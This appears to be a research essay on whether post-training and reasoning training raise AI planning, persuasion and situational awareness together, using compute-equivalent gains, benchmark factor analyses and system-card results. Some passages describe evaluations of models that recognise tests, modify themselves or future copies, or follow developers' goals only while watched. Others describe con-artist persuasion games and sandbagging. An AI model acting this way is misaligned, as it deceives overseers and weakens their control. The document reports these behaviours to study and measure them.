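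The division between training and extended thinking isn't clean. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the effect credited to training may come from longer answers. The first step also includes anything else Anthropic changed between the two models. Extended thinking then increased output by another 10 to 20 times, and a different thinking budget would have given a different split. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), the best balance between training and inference also varies with the model's size and the task's difficulty.

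The method compares models with and without an enhancement, but outsiders often have to guess which model is the version without it. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from an earlier version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, so comparing the two would miss some of the enhancement's effect. Epoch AI also had too few scores to fit curves for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, and had no compute estimates for Gemini. The central estimate of 10x therefore depends on two companies' models and a handful of benchmarks.

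A bias in the other direction arises because larger models in a series are usually newer and benefit from better training methods, but the fitted curve attributes all of their improvement to compute. This makes the curve too steep, so it underestimates the extra compute needed to match a reasoning model.

### Why some tasks gain more than others

Epoch AI compared average scores for pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models across the benchmarks it tracks. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks and rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. These gains were broader than those from most of the methods in the 2023 survey, though percentage points don't measure how much extra pretraining would have produced the same improvement.

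The benchmarks with almost no gain included one for creative fiction and one for identifying where a photograph was taken. OpenAI also reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing with o1-preview. Epoch AI suggests that these tasks are harder than mathematics to check automatically, and so harder to train on. Developers have also put much more effort into mathematics.

Gains are more likely to be small on tasks whose answers are hard to check, but there are exceptions. Reasoning models did better than GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which tests creative answers to open-ended questions, even though GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing and probably used more training compute.

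An automatic check doesn't guarantee a large gain either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of progress. On three of them (a general capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times faster than non-reasoning models. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, even though a program can score it. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code for a machine-learning task, and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused on training for such conditions. However, it had only about a year of earlier data, so it could have missed a change.

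*Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B on teaching skills with its thinking on and off, so the comparison involves only one model. Thinking improved the results in 18 of 20 groups of tasks. The two exceptions tested judgement about how to teach rather than knowledge of a subject. Two groups are weak evidence, but they fit the pattern of smaller gains where the best answer is a matter of judgement.

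Benchmark selection makes the gains look more general than they are. A benchmark needs answers that are easy to score, and developers can often use the same kind of scoring as a training reward. A survey of benchmarks will therefore include too many of the tasks on which reasoning training works best.

Planning is easier to check than persuasion, so it is favoured here too. Situational awareness is an odd case. Researchers who mix test transcripts with real ones know which are which, so they could easily reward a model for telling them apart, but they usually have no reason to.

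### Are there better estimates from 2026?

Later work has added little. A 2026 review by Epoch AI lists three estimates for post-training: the 2023 survey, the 2025 calculation for reasoning models, and an informal figure of 3x a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. The review found too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend.

Controlled experiments avoid having to guess which models belong together. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes training a small version of GPT-2 with and without changes to its design. Three changes together gave a training compute gain of about 3.5x. However, the team calculated the gain from the model's error in predicting text, which gives one number per change and can't show which tasks benefited. The experiments also left out post-training and longer thinking.

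In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before moving, and applied reinforcement learning to puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every correct move in a puzzle. They varied the compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning separately, in 36 combinations.

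Reinforcement learning consistently improved pass@1, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models, where the same compute often helped more in pretraining. The researchers did not calculate compute-equivalent gains, but their results imply that the same training could have a large gain with one attempt per puzzle and a gain close to 1x with sixteen. Anyone publishing such a figure therefore needs to state how many attempts were allowed.

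Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added roughly the same number of points over the range tested. The gain was larger for models with more pretraining, and the same was true for a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. A gain measured on a small model may therefore understate the gain on a large one.

### What the persuasion trials imply

Nobody appears to have published a compute-equivalent gain for persuasion, but the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues contain the numbers for a rough one. If a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds b points of persuasion and an enhancement adds d points, then

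CEG = 10^(d/b)

The table uses the team's values of b for all models (1.59) and for those with identical training in dialogue (1.83).

| Change | Points added | CEG if b = 1.59 | CEG if b = 1.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 160x | 80x |
| Reward-model selection, open-weight models | 2.32 | 29x | 19x |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 28x | 18x |
| Reward-model selection, developers' own models | 0.63 | 2.5x | 2.2x |
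| Personalisation | 0.43 | 1.9x | 1.7x |

A one-line instruction thus seems to help as much as increasing pretraining compute more than tenfold. Much of this is because b is low, so even a modest improvement converts to a lot of compute. The 95% interval for the first value of b is also wide, from 1.07 to 2.13, so the gain for GPT-4o could be anywhere from about 44x to nearly 1,900x, even if its measured effect were exact.

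For models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, b was only 0.32. At that value, the GPT-4o update would be equivalent to more than ten billion times its pretraining compute, a meaningless figure. The calculation therefore works worst for the commercial models that matter most for forecasts.

GPT-4o's 80x or 160x for persuasion and o1's 9x on GPQA Diamond describe different updates, and the persuasion trials don't provide a matching figure for planning. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that persuasion gains more than scientific reasoning.

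### Why situational awareness has no agreed baseline

Researchers disagree about whether situational awareness increases with scale at all. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that evaluation awareness increases predictably with size. If that is right, one could fit a curve and calculate a gain in the usual way.

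Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no consistent trend with model size. He asked 11 models to classify 400 descriptions of situations, half from evaluations and half from real use. In the Gemma 2 family, accuracy fell from 77% at 2 billion parameters to 61% at 9 billion and 51% at 27 billion, which is about chance. In Qwen 2.5, it was 47.5% at 3 billion, 61.5% at 14 billion and 58.8% at 32 billion.

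A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity also did not get steadily better at separating the two kinds of situation as model size increased. Its performance fell with size in Gemma 2 and fluctuated in Qwen 2.5.

On Manek's Gemma results, the compute-equivalent gain could record a clear improvement as a loss of compute, as it did for chain-of-thought prompting on Aqua. If a training method raised the 9-billion-parameter model from 61% to 77%, it would only match the score of the unenhanced 2-billion-parameter model.

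Manek argues that the earlier study included too few sizes per family to notice such reversals. That criticism is fair for some families, but the earlier study tested five sizes of Gemma 3. It also excluded Qwen because of anomalous results that it linked to contaminated benchmarks, while Manek's checks found no sign that the models had memorised the test. The studies used different families, so evaluation awareness may rise with size in some and not in others. In that case, a gain calculated for one family would not apply to the next.

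### A study that could compare all three

A useful study would start with one family of base models in at least four or five sizes, with known training compute and the same pretraining data. Every model would get the same light training in dialogue, as in the persuasion trials. The researchers would then give a copy of each model the same reasoning training and test both versions on all three capabilities. To separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of longer thinking, they would need to fix the token budget and run the reasoning-trained models with thinking on and off.

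Planning would be the easiest to measure, using long tasks that change halfway through and that a program can check. Persuasion would need thousands of participants because, with b at 1.83, a method worth 30x training compute would shift opinion by only 1.83 points more than one worth 3x. Trials can detect a difference that small, since Hackenburg and colleagues reliably distinguished GPT-4o from GPT-4.5 when their effects differed by 1.25 points.

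The study might fail on situational awareness. The researchers would first have to check that recognition of tests improves with model size in the family they chose. If it didn't, they could look for another measure that does, such as knowledge of how developers train and deploy models. If they found none, they could still report the change in accuracy, but they couldn't convert it into compute or compare it with the other two gains.

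## Statistics across many models: is there one general capability?

Researchers can use existing scores from hundreds of language models on the same benchmarks to look for abilities that go together. If the models that are best at mathematics are also best at coding and history, one underlying ability may explain all three. If so, an elicitation jump that raised this ability would also raise many others.

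### From a table of scores to a general factor

Suppose four models take three tests and get these invented scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 90 |

The correlation between two tests is 1 if their scores rise together along a straight line and 0 if there is no such tendency. Here it is 0.99 for mathematics and history, 0.85 for mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for coding and history.

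Principal component analysis puts the tests on a common scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. In this table, the weights are 0.60 for mathematics, 0.55 for coding and 0.58 for history. This sum, called the first component, captures 92% of the variance (a measure of how much the scores differ), so one number per model reproduces most of the table. The second component captures nearly all the remaining variance, which comes mainly from model C coding better than its other scores suggest and model D coding worse.

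Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where scores come from. In the simplest version, there is one general factor:

score = loading × general factor + specific ability + noise

Each model has one value of the general factor, and each test has a loading that shows how strongly its scores depend on that factor. The specific part is ability that applies only to one test, and the noise includes lucky guesses. If all the scores are on a common scale, the square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the general factor explains. A loading of 0.9 means 81%, and 0.8 means 64%. If nothing else connects two tests with these loadings, their correlation is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

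Even random scores have a largest component, so researchers often repeat the calculation on random tables of the same size and keep only the components larger than chance would produce.

### One factor or several?

In an early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors rather than a single one. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and the prediction of ordinary text. A model that was strong in one tended to be strong in the others, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.51. But they had only 29 models, and the three factors fitted the scores poorly by the usual standards.

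Capabilities look more unified in larger samples. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in typical tests of human intelligence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one factor that accounted for 75%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses newer benchmarks, including some for agents, and its first component captures only about half of the variance.

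| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, with 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with 66%, plus a weaker one for knowledge and reading |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | First component with about 50%, plus a weak second one |

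The percentages are not directly comparable because they depend on the choice of tests. Three of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests combine subjects from the same large exam, and their scores correlate at 0.98 to 0.99. Such near-copies make any shared factor look bigger. A model with only a general factor fitted their data poorly. To get an acceptable fit, they had to add the second factor and allow extra links between three pairs of similar tests.

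Epoch AI's second component contrasts agentic benchmarks with vision and very difficult mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, hence the name "Claudiness". The component is barely larger than expected by chance, but it matches Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on agentic coding. It suggests that a developer can improve agentic skills without improving mathematics as much.

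Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a similar pattern. Their method, which Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index, gives each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty, and predicts scores from the difference. Claude models did better than predicted at repairing software and worse on a benchmark with images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't fully describe a model and say they used one for simplicity.

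Another way to look for a general ability is to compare how benchmarks rank models. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories (a methods note swaps these last two figures, apparently by mistake). A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

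However, some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common. If two benchmarks ranked five models at random, their rank correlation would still be 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

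Planning and persuasion could improve together whether or not they depend on one general capability. If they do, a method that improved planning would also improve persuasion without anyone aiming for it. If they don't, both would improve in the same release only if the developer had worked on both, and one could fall behind again if the developer cut spending on it.

Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. It gives more weight to developers' heavy investment in industry-specific training data and environments, which they would have less reason to make if every skill improved together. But it also notes that this training might still help with other tasks.

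Epoch AI suggests telling the two worlds apart by finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and checking whether it correlates with general capability. A high correlation would favour the deep world. This test is difficult to run because outsiders don't know what models have trained on. Benchmarks also get more attention if the best models do badly on them, which creates a selection effect.

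Haznitrama and colleagues ran a similar check. They gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology, the study of how brain function relates to behaviour. The models had to complete patterns, search boxes without repeating themselves, and work out a sorting rule that changed without warning. Their average scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But for the pattern puzzles shown as images, the correlation was only 0.09. With so few models, neither figure is precise, and a researcher who used only one of these tests could have reached either conclusion, depending on the test.

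Training experiments can go further because they control what the models learn. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) kept model size constant and changed the mixture of pretraining data. It reports that many benchmarks were negatively correlated across mixtures in models with 240 million parameters. Data that improved one ability often made another worse, especially when one of the two was common sense. Fine-tuning mostly preserved these relationships. Models with 1 billion parameters showed more positive correlations, mainly between benchmarks of the same kind.

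This favours the contingent explanation, at least for small models. Once size no longer separates strong models from weak ones, improving one ability can weaken another. This trade-off may ease as models grow, because a larger network has more capacity for several skills.

### What else can create a general factor

Models from different years differ in almost everything, including their size, data and training methods. METR's time-horizon results, which Epoch AI includes in its correlations, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 would outscore GPT-2 XL on almost any test. When a dataset includes many such comparisons, scores on different tests will be highly correlated even if the abilities they measure have nothing in common except that developers improved all of them over those six years.

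In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. The thesis analyzes 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as tracking shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the explained variance. When Kearns fitted a statistical model that includes size and links ability to scores with an S-shaped curve, that factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance.

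The thesis also reports a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, in which the shares are 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to have split the factor, and adding size changed little, which weakens the case for calling the factor a proxy for size. The remaining correlation of 0.48 is also substantial, about as high as the correlations between different tests of human ability. But it doesn't have to come from a shared ability, because parameter count leaves out the amount and quality of the training data, which can also raise many scores at once.

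*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) instead compares only models from the same period, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variance. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived, it explained 64%. Taken at face value, the drop suggests that reasoning training made models' abilities less uniform, which would be consistent with some capabilities jumping more than others.

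Krakauer calls the results provisional, and four models are far too few to establish a change. Four models' scores can have at most three principal components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated. Leading models were also scoring near the maximum on some of these benchmarks by then, where small differences are mostly noise.

Another problem is that many models are closely related. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed those with nearly identical scores or similar names, which left 591. Less strict filters that kept 1,599 or 2,415 models hardly changed their results. But models with different names can still come from the same base model, so the 591 models provide fewer than 591 independent observations.

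Most models have also been tested on only some of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible scores. For its component analysis, Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This can exaggerate a general pattern, because the estimated scores follow the trends in the observed ones and leave out a model's individual strengths and weaknesses.

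Finally, a factor can describe only the abilities that the benchmarks measure. These analyses cover knowledge, reasoning, coding and computer use, but none tests how well a model persuades people or whether it can recognise an evaluation. The closest they come to safety is two benchmarks in Burnell and colleagues' data: BBQ, which tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Both loaded on the reasoning factor about as strongly as school mathematics did. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a model may have to reason to avoid the familiar wrong answer. A measure can therefore concern safety and still rise with general ability. Persuasion and situational awareness would each need to be tested separately to see whether the same holds.

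### Comparing changes within matched pairs

All of these correlations compare different models, whereas the claim about elicitation jumps concerns the same model before and after a change. The two can give opposite answers. In this invented example, four base models go through post-training:

| Base model | Planning, before → after | Gain | Persuasion, before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
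| A | 10 → 30 | 20 | 12 → 14 | 2 |
| B | 30 → 35 | 5 | 31 → 41 | 10 |
| C | 50 → 65 | 15 | 52 → 56 | 4 |
| D | 70 → 80 | 10 | 69 → 77 | 8 |

Across all eight versions, planning and persuasion scores have a correlation of 0.96, because the stronger base models are better at both. But the gains from post-training have a correlation of −0.99, and the model that gained most in planning gained least in persuasion. Someone who saw only the scores would find a strong general factor and might wrongly expect post-training that especially improves planning to especially improve persuasion too.

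Researchers need the average gain in each ability as well as the correlation between the gains. If a training method added exactly 10 points to both abilities in every model, the gains would not vary, so they would have no correlation even though both abilities improved every time.

*SkillEval* (2026) compares 81 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 100 skills inferred from benchmark questions. Only 14 skills changed significantly after a strict correction for testing so many at once. The skills behind IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions, changed most on average. Some of the other 86 skills may have changed by amounts too small to detect, but the pattern looks more like a selective improvement than a general one. With the same data, researchers could check, for each pair of skills, whether the models that gained most in one also gained most in the other.

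Other comparisons with base models suggest that post-training improves some capabilities more than others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that base models score close to the best post-trained models with similar training compute on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, but far lower on difficult mathematics and following instructions. *CapTrack* (2026) measures how post-training changes a model's underlying competence, its behaviour and how it carries out tasks. The trade-offs between these vary in strength with the model's family and size, so a result from one pair of base and post-trained models may not apply to another.

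Burnell and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). Their sample includes several sizes of GPT-3 and its instruction-tuned successor InstructGPT, which could be compared as matched pairs. But the correlations cover all 29 models, so they mix the effect of instruction tuning with other differences between the models.

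Switching a model's reasoning on and off creates a matched pair with identical weights. Epoch AI's component analysis can't use such pairs, because it combines all of a model's reasoning settings and keeps only the best score on each benchmark. Haznitrama and colleagues compared four models with and without reasoning on their pattern puzzles, and the effect differed between versions of the same kind of puzzle. Turning reasoning off consistently improved results on multiple-choice puzzles in text form, but had no consistent effect when the models had to write out the answer or when the puzzles were images. Some of the improvement may have come from avoiding very long chains of thought that used up the output limit.

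A positive correlation between gains would not show whether the deep or the contingent explanation is right. A company that spends heavily on training for mathematics may also spend heavily on training for conversation, so its models would gain more than others in both. To rule this out, researchers could start from one base model and change only the post-training.

*OpenDataArena* (2025) comes close to this design. It fine-tunes the same three base models on many datasets and tests each resulting model. Among the best datasets, scores in mathematics and code varied widely, especially for Llama 3.1 8B, while scores for general instruction following varied much less. For each base model, researchers could check whether the datasets that helped most with mathematics also helped most with code. They could also give the model increasing amounts of training in one skill and see whether another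 skill improved too. If persuasion kept improving as a model received more training in long software tasks, that would be much better evidence for a shared ability than any general factor.

Running such a test for persuasion would be expensive. Even with perfect measurements, researchers would need about 30 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between gains in planning and gains in persuasion. If half of the measured variation in persuasion gains were noise, the measured correlation would shrink to about 0.35, and they would need about 60 pairs. Each pair would also need its own trial, possibly with thousands of participants.

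## The historical record: what moved together from instruction tuning to reasoning models and agents

A study with dozens of matched pairs would be expensive, but developers have already produced a few rough pairs by releasing their models. These come from three periods: instruction and preference tuning in 2022 and 2023, reasoning training in 2024 and 2025, and large-scale agentic training since 2025.

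### Instruction and preference tuning

METR's comparison of GPT-4 with its base model is the clearest measurement of planning from the first period. Post-training raised success on agentic tasks from 5% to 20%, though some of that gain probably came from following instructions better rather than planning better.

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) tests models' self-knowledge, for example whether they can tell if they wrote a certain text or if a prompt comes from a test. Training base models into chat models raised their scores on this dataset but did not raise their scores on tests of general knowledge.

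There is no equally good comparison for persuasion. In OpenAI's early tests, GPT-3.5 scored at the 38th percentile of people who argue on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and GPT-4o later reached the 80th to 90th. Both are chat models, and OpenAI changed both pretraining and post-training between them. But this large rise came before reasoning models.

### Reasoning training and planning

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested both within about a week on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The 600 problems had three to five blocks and needed 2 to 16 steps. o1-preview solved 97.8% of them, compared with 35.5% for GPT-4o and 62.6% for Llama 3.1 405B, the best earlier model.

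The team also disguised the problems by changing the names of objects and actions. GPT-4o then solved none of them, while o1-preview solved 52.8%. When the team used new random strings as names, o1-preview still solved 37.3%, so it can't simply have memorised the answers.

The gain shrank quickly on longer problems. On 110 problems that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%, mostly the shorter ones. When the researchers made the goal impossible, it recognised this 27% of the time and wrote a complete but useless plan 54% of the time. A hundred problems cost about $42 with o1-preview and $0.65 with GPT-4o. An ordinary planning program solved every standard problem in about a quarter of a second. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) also found significant improvements at a steep cost, and adding an external program to check the plans improved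 the results further.

Planning improved much less when o1-preview had to act. The September version of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* reports METR's finding that o1-preview did worse than existing public models in a simple scaffold because it struggled to use tools and respond to feedback. With a scaffold adapted to it, o1-preview only matched the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR thought that more thinking time or a little fine-tuning would probably help, since few of the failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits.

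### What METR's time horizons measure

METR now summarises such results as time horizons. To estimate one, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time t that a task takes a skilled person:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 90 minutes and b is 1, the model completes 20% of six-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 22 minutes. A 90-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean someone can rely on the model to complete a 90-minute task.

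In early 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes for GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training. Two months later, it estimated about 90 minutes for o3 and 75 minutes for the smaller o4-mini. But METR had updated its tasks in between, and OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* says the results aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. METR also tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 in a scaffold optimised for o1.

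A longer time horizon can also come from better coding or tool use. In Pattern Labs' cybersecurity tests, o3 showed some strategic planning but sometimes treated a small setback as a serious failure and changed its whole strategy. Still, the rise from GPT-4.5 to o3 fits Epoch AI's finding that time horizons jumped with the first reasoning models and then grew faster.

### Reasoning training and situational awareness

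Apollo Research compared GPT-4o with both o1 models before their release. It rated each ability strong if a model passed at least half of the hard tasks, moderate if it passed at medium difficulty, and weak if it passed only easy tasks.

| Ability | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of itself | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Using that knowledge in a task | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
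| Answering questions about what others believe | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Using others' beliefs in a task | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
| Using both kinds of knowledge in a task | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

The first row uses three tasks from the Situational Awareness Dataset. In the second row, an agent has to notice that it can't finish a task without modifying itself or a future copy of itself. In the last row, it has to recognise that its goals differ from its developers' and follow theirs only while they are watching.

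o1-preview did better than GPT-4o in every row where GPT-4o wasn't already rated strong. Part of this could be an indirect effect of better planning, because three of the rows involve carrying out a task. That explanation works less well for the first row, which consists of questions. The ratings are also coarse. A model that moves from 49% to 51% on the hard tasks goes from moderate to strong.

o1-mini showed no improvement over GPT-4o, although it too is a reasoning model. This may be because it is smaller. On Blocksworld, o1-mini solved 56.6% of the problems and GPT-4o mini, a small model without reasoning training, solved 8.8%. If GPT-4o mini's situational awareness was weaker than GPT-4o's, o1-mini could have gained a lot and only drawn level with the larger model. Apollo's comparison didn't include GPT-4o mini.

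### Reasoning training and persuasion

In ChangeMyView, one of OpenAI's persuasion tests, people rated arguments by models and Reddit users from 1 to 5. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (December 2024 version) places GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 all at about the 80th to 90th percentile, which means that a random argument by one of these models has about an 80% to 90% chance of getting a higher rating than a random human one.

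This range could hide a real difference. If human and model ratings follow bell curves of equal width, moving from the 80th to the 90th percentile takes an improvement of about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with about 1.6 for moving from GPT-3.5's 38th percentile to the 80th.

OpenAI also asked people which of two short political messages they found more persuasive. o1 without its final safety training won 47.1% of comparisons with GPT-4o, and the released o1 refused the task. In January 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reported a 53.3% win rate for o1, but GPT-4o beat o3-mini. Both o1 figures are close to 50%.

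However, OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o, so it wasn't a fixed baseline. The December tests used a recent version trained on more data about user preferences. Reasoning training may have made o1 more persuasive than the original GPT-4o, and preference training may have improved GPT-4o by a similar amount. In the human trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, a later update also made GPT-4o more persuasive.

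The other two tests are games in which the model talks to GPT-4o. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist who tries to get a payment from someone who has just received $100. In MakeMeSay, it has to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without GPT-4o guessing what the word is. The table combines results from several system cards.

| Model | ChangeMyView percentile | Wins at MakeMeSay | Receives a payment in MakeMePay |
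|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 80th–90th | About 20% above GPT-4o | 27% |
| o3-mini without safety training | 80th–90th | 73% | 79% |
| o3-mini as released | 80th–90th | 62% | — |
| Deep research, without browsing | 80th–90th | 24% | 36% |
| GPT-4.5 | — | 72% | 57% |

OpenAI suggested in the o3-mini card that success at MakeMeSay is correlated with a model's intelligence. The next month's results fit that suggestion badly. Deep research, an early version of o3 that OpenAI tuned for web research, won fewer games than GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*. GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, did about as well as the best version of o3-mini. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that GPT-4.5 did worse than o1 and o3-mini on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities.

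o1's gain at MakeMeSay may also come from planning, because the player has to steer a conversation towards a word without making the target suspicious. MakeMePay depends on what one counts. GPT-4.5 often asked for just two or three dollars, which got it the most payments among the released models. But deep research collected more money, 21% of the total available.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting persuasion

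In February 2025, OpenAI said it was reconsidering how it tested persuasion. It noted that real-world influence also depends on how people personalise content, spread it at scale and present it over time. The influence operations it had detected often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence, which a test of single Reddit arguments can't measure.

Two months later, OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, its process for testing and controlling severe risks. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI will instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour,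 limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It doesn't say which of the five criteria persuasion failed to meet.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI didn't even keep persuasion as a "research category", the label for risks OpenAI still needs to understand better. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators.

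The change also affects comparisons of the three capabilities. The research categories still include long-range autonomy, which requires planning, and sandbagging, which can depend on a model recognising a test. Persuasion remains only as part of long-range autonomy, whose definition includes successful social engineering when an attack requires it. The o3 and o4-mini card was the first under the new rules, and persuasion isn't among its tracked categories. GPT-4.5's card therefore seems to be the only one from this period with both a METR time horizon and OpenAI's persuasion scores.

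### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 are useful to compare because they share a known base model and DeepSeek published the weights of both. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning training, though, because V3 learned partly from an earlier model in the R1 series.

Suppose the base model would score 30 on a planning test after ordinary chat training. Imitating reasoning examples raises V3 to 45, and full reasoning training raises R1 to 70. The released models differ by 25 points, although reasoning training added 40. If the examples improved mathematics and planning but not persuasion, comparing V3 with R1 would understate only the first two gains, so the gains would look more even than they were.

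The comparison could also err in the opposite direction. If the examples made V3 more persuasive by teaching it to build better arguments, the comparison would understate how much reasoning training improved persuasion. The researcher therefore has to know both that the two models share a base model and that neither was trained on examples from a model related to the other.

### A generation built mainly on post-training

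GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best historical example of post-training replacing pretraining. Each previous GPT generation used roughly 100 times more training compute than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but did better on useful tasks such as coding and search.

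Epoch AI explains this with rough costs. OpenAI might have spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new reasoning methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could produce an equally good model overall. Since post-training was a small part of the total, OpenAI could also increase spending on it manyfold before it became expensive.

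Using these methods on GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, training data and time, while OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an existing Claude model. So OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model.

Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Such growth can't last long, because post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. After that, each further increase would add substantially to the total cost.

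These estimates cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A larger model might also have written some of GPT-5's training data, in which case part of the larger model's compute arguably belongs in the total. Even so, the case shows that a developer can produce a new leading model in months without a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI mentions gains in coding and search, which don't show whether the same training made GPT-5 more persuasive or more aware of its situation.

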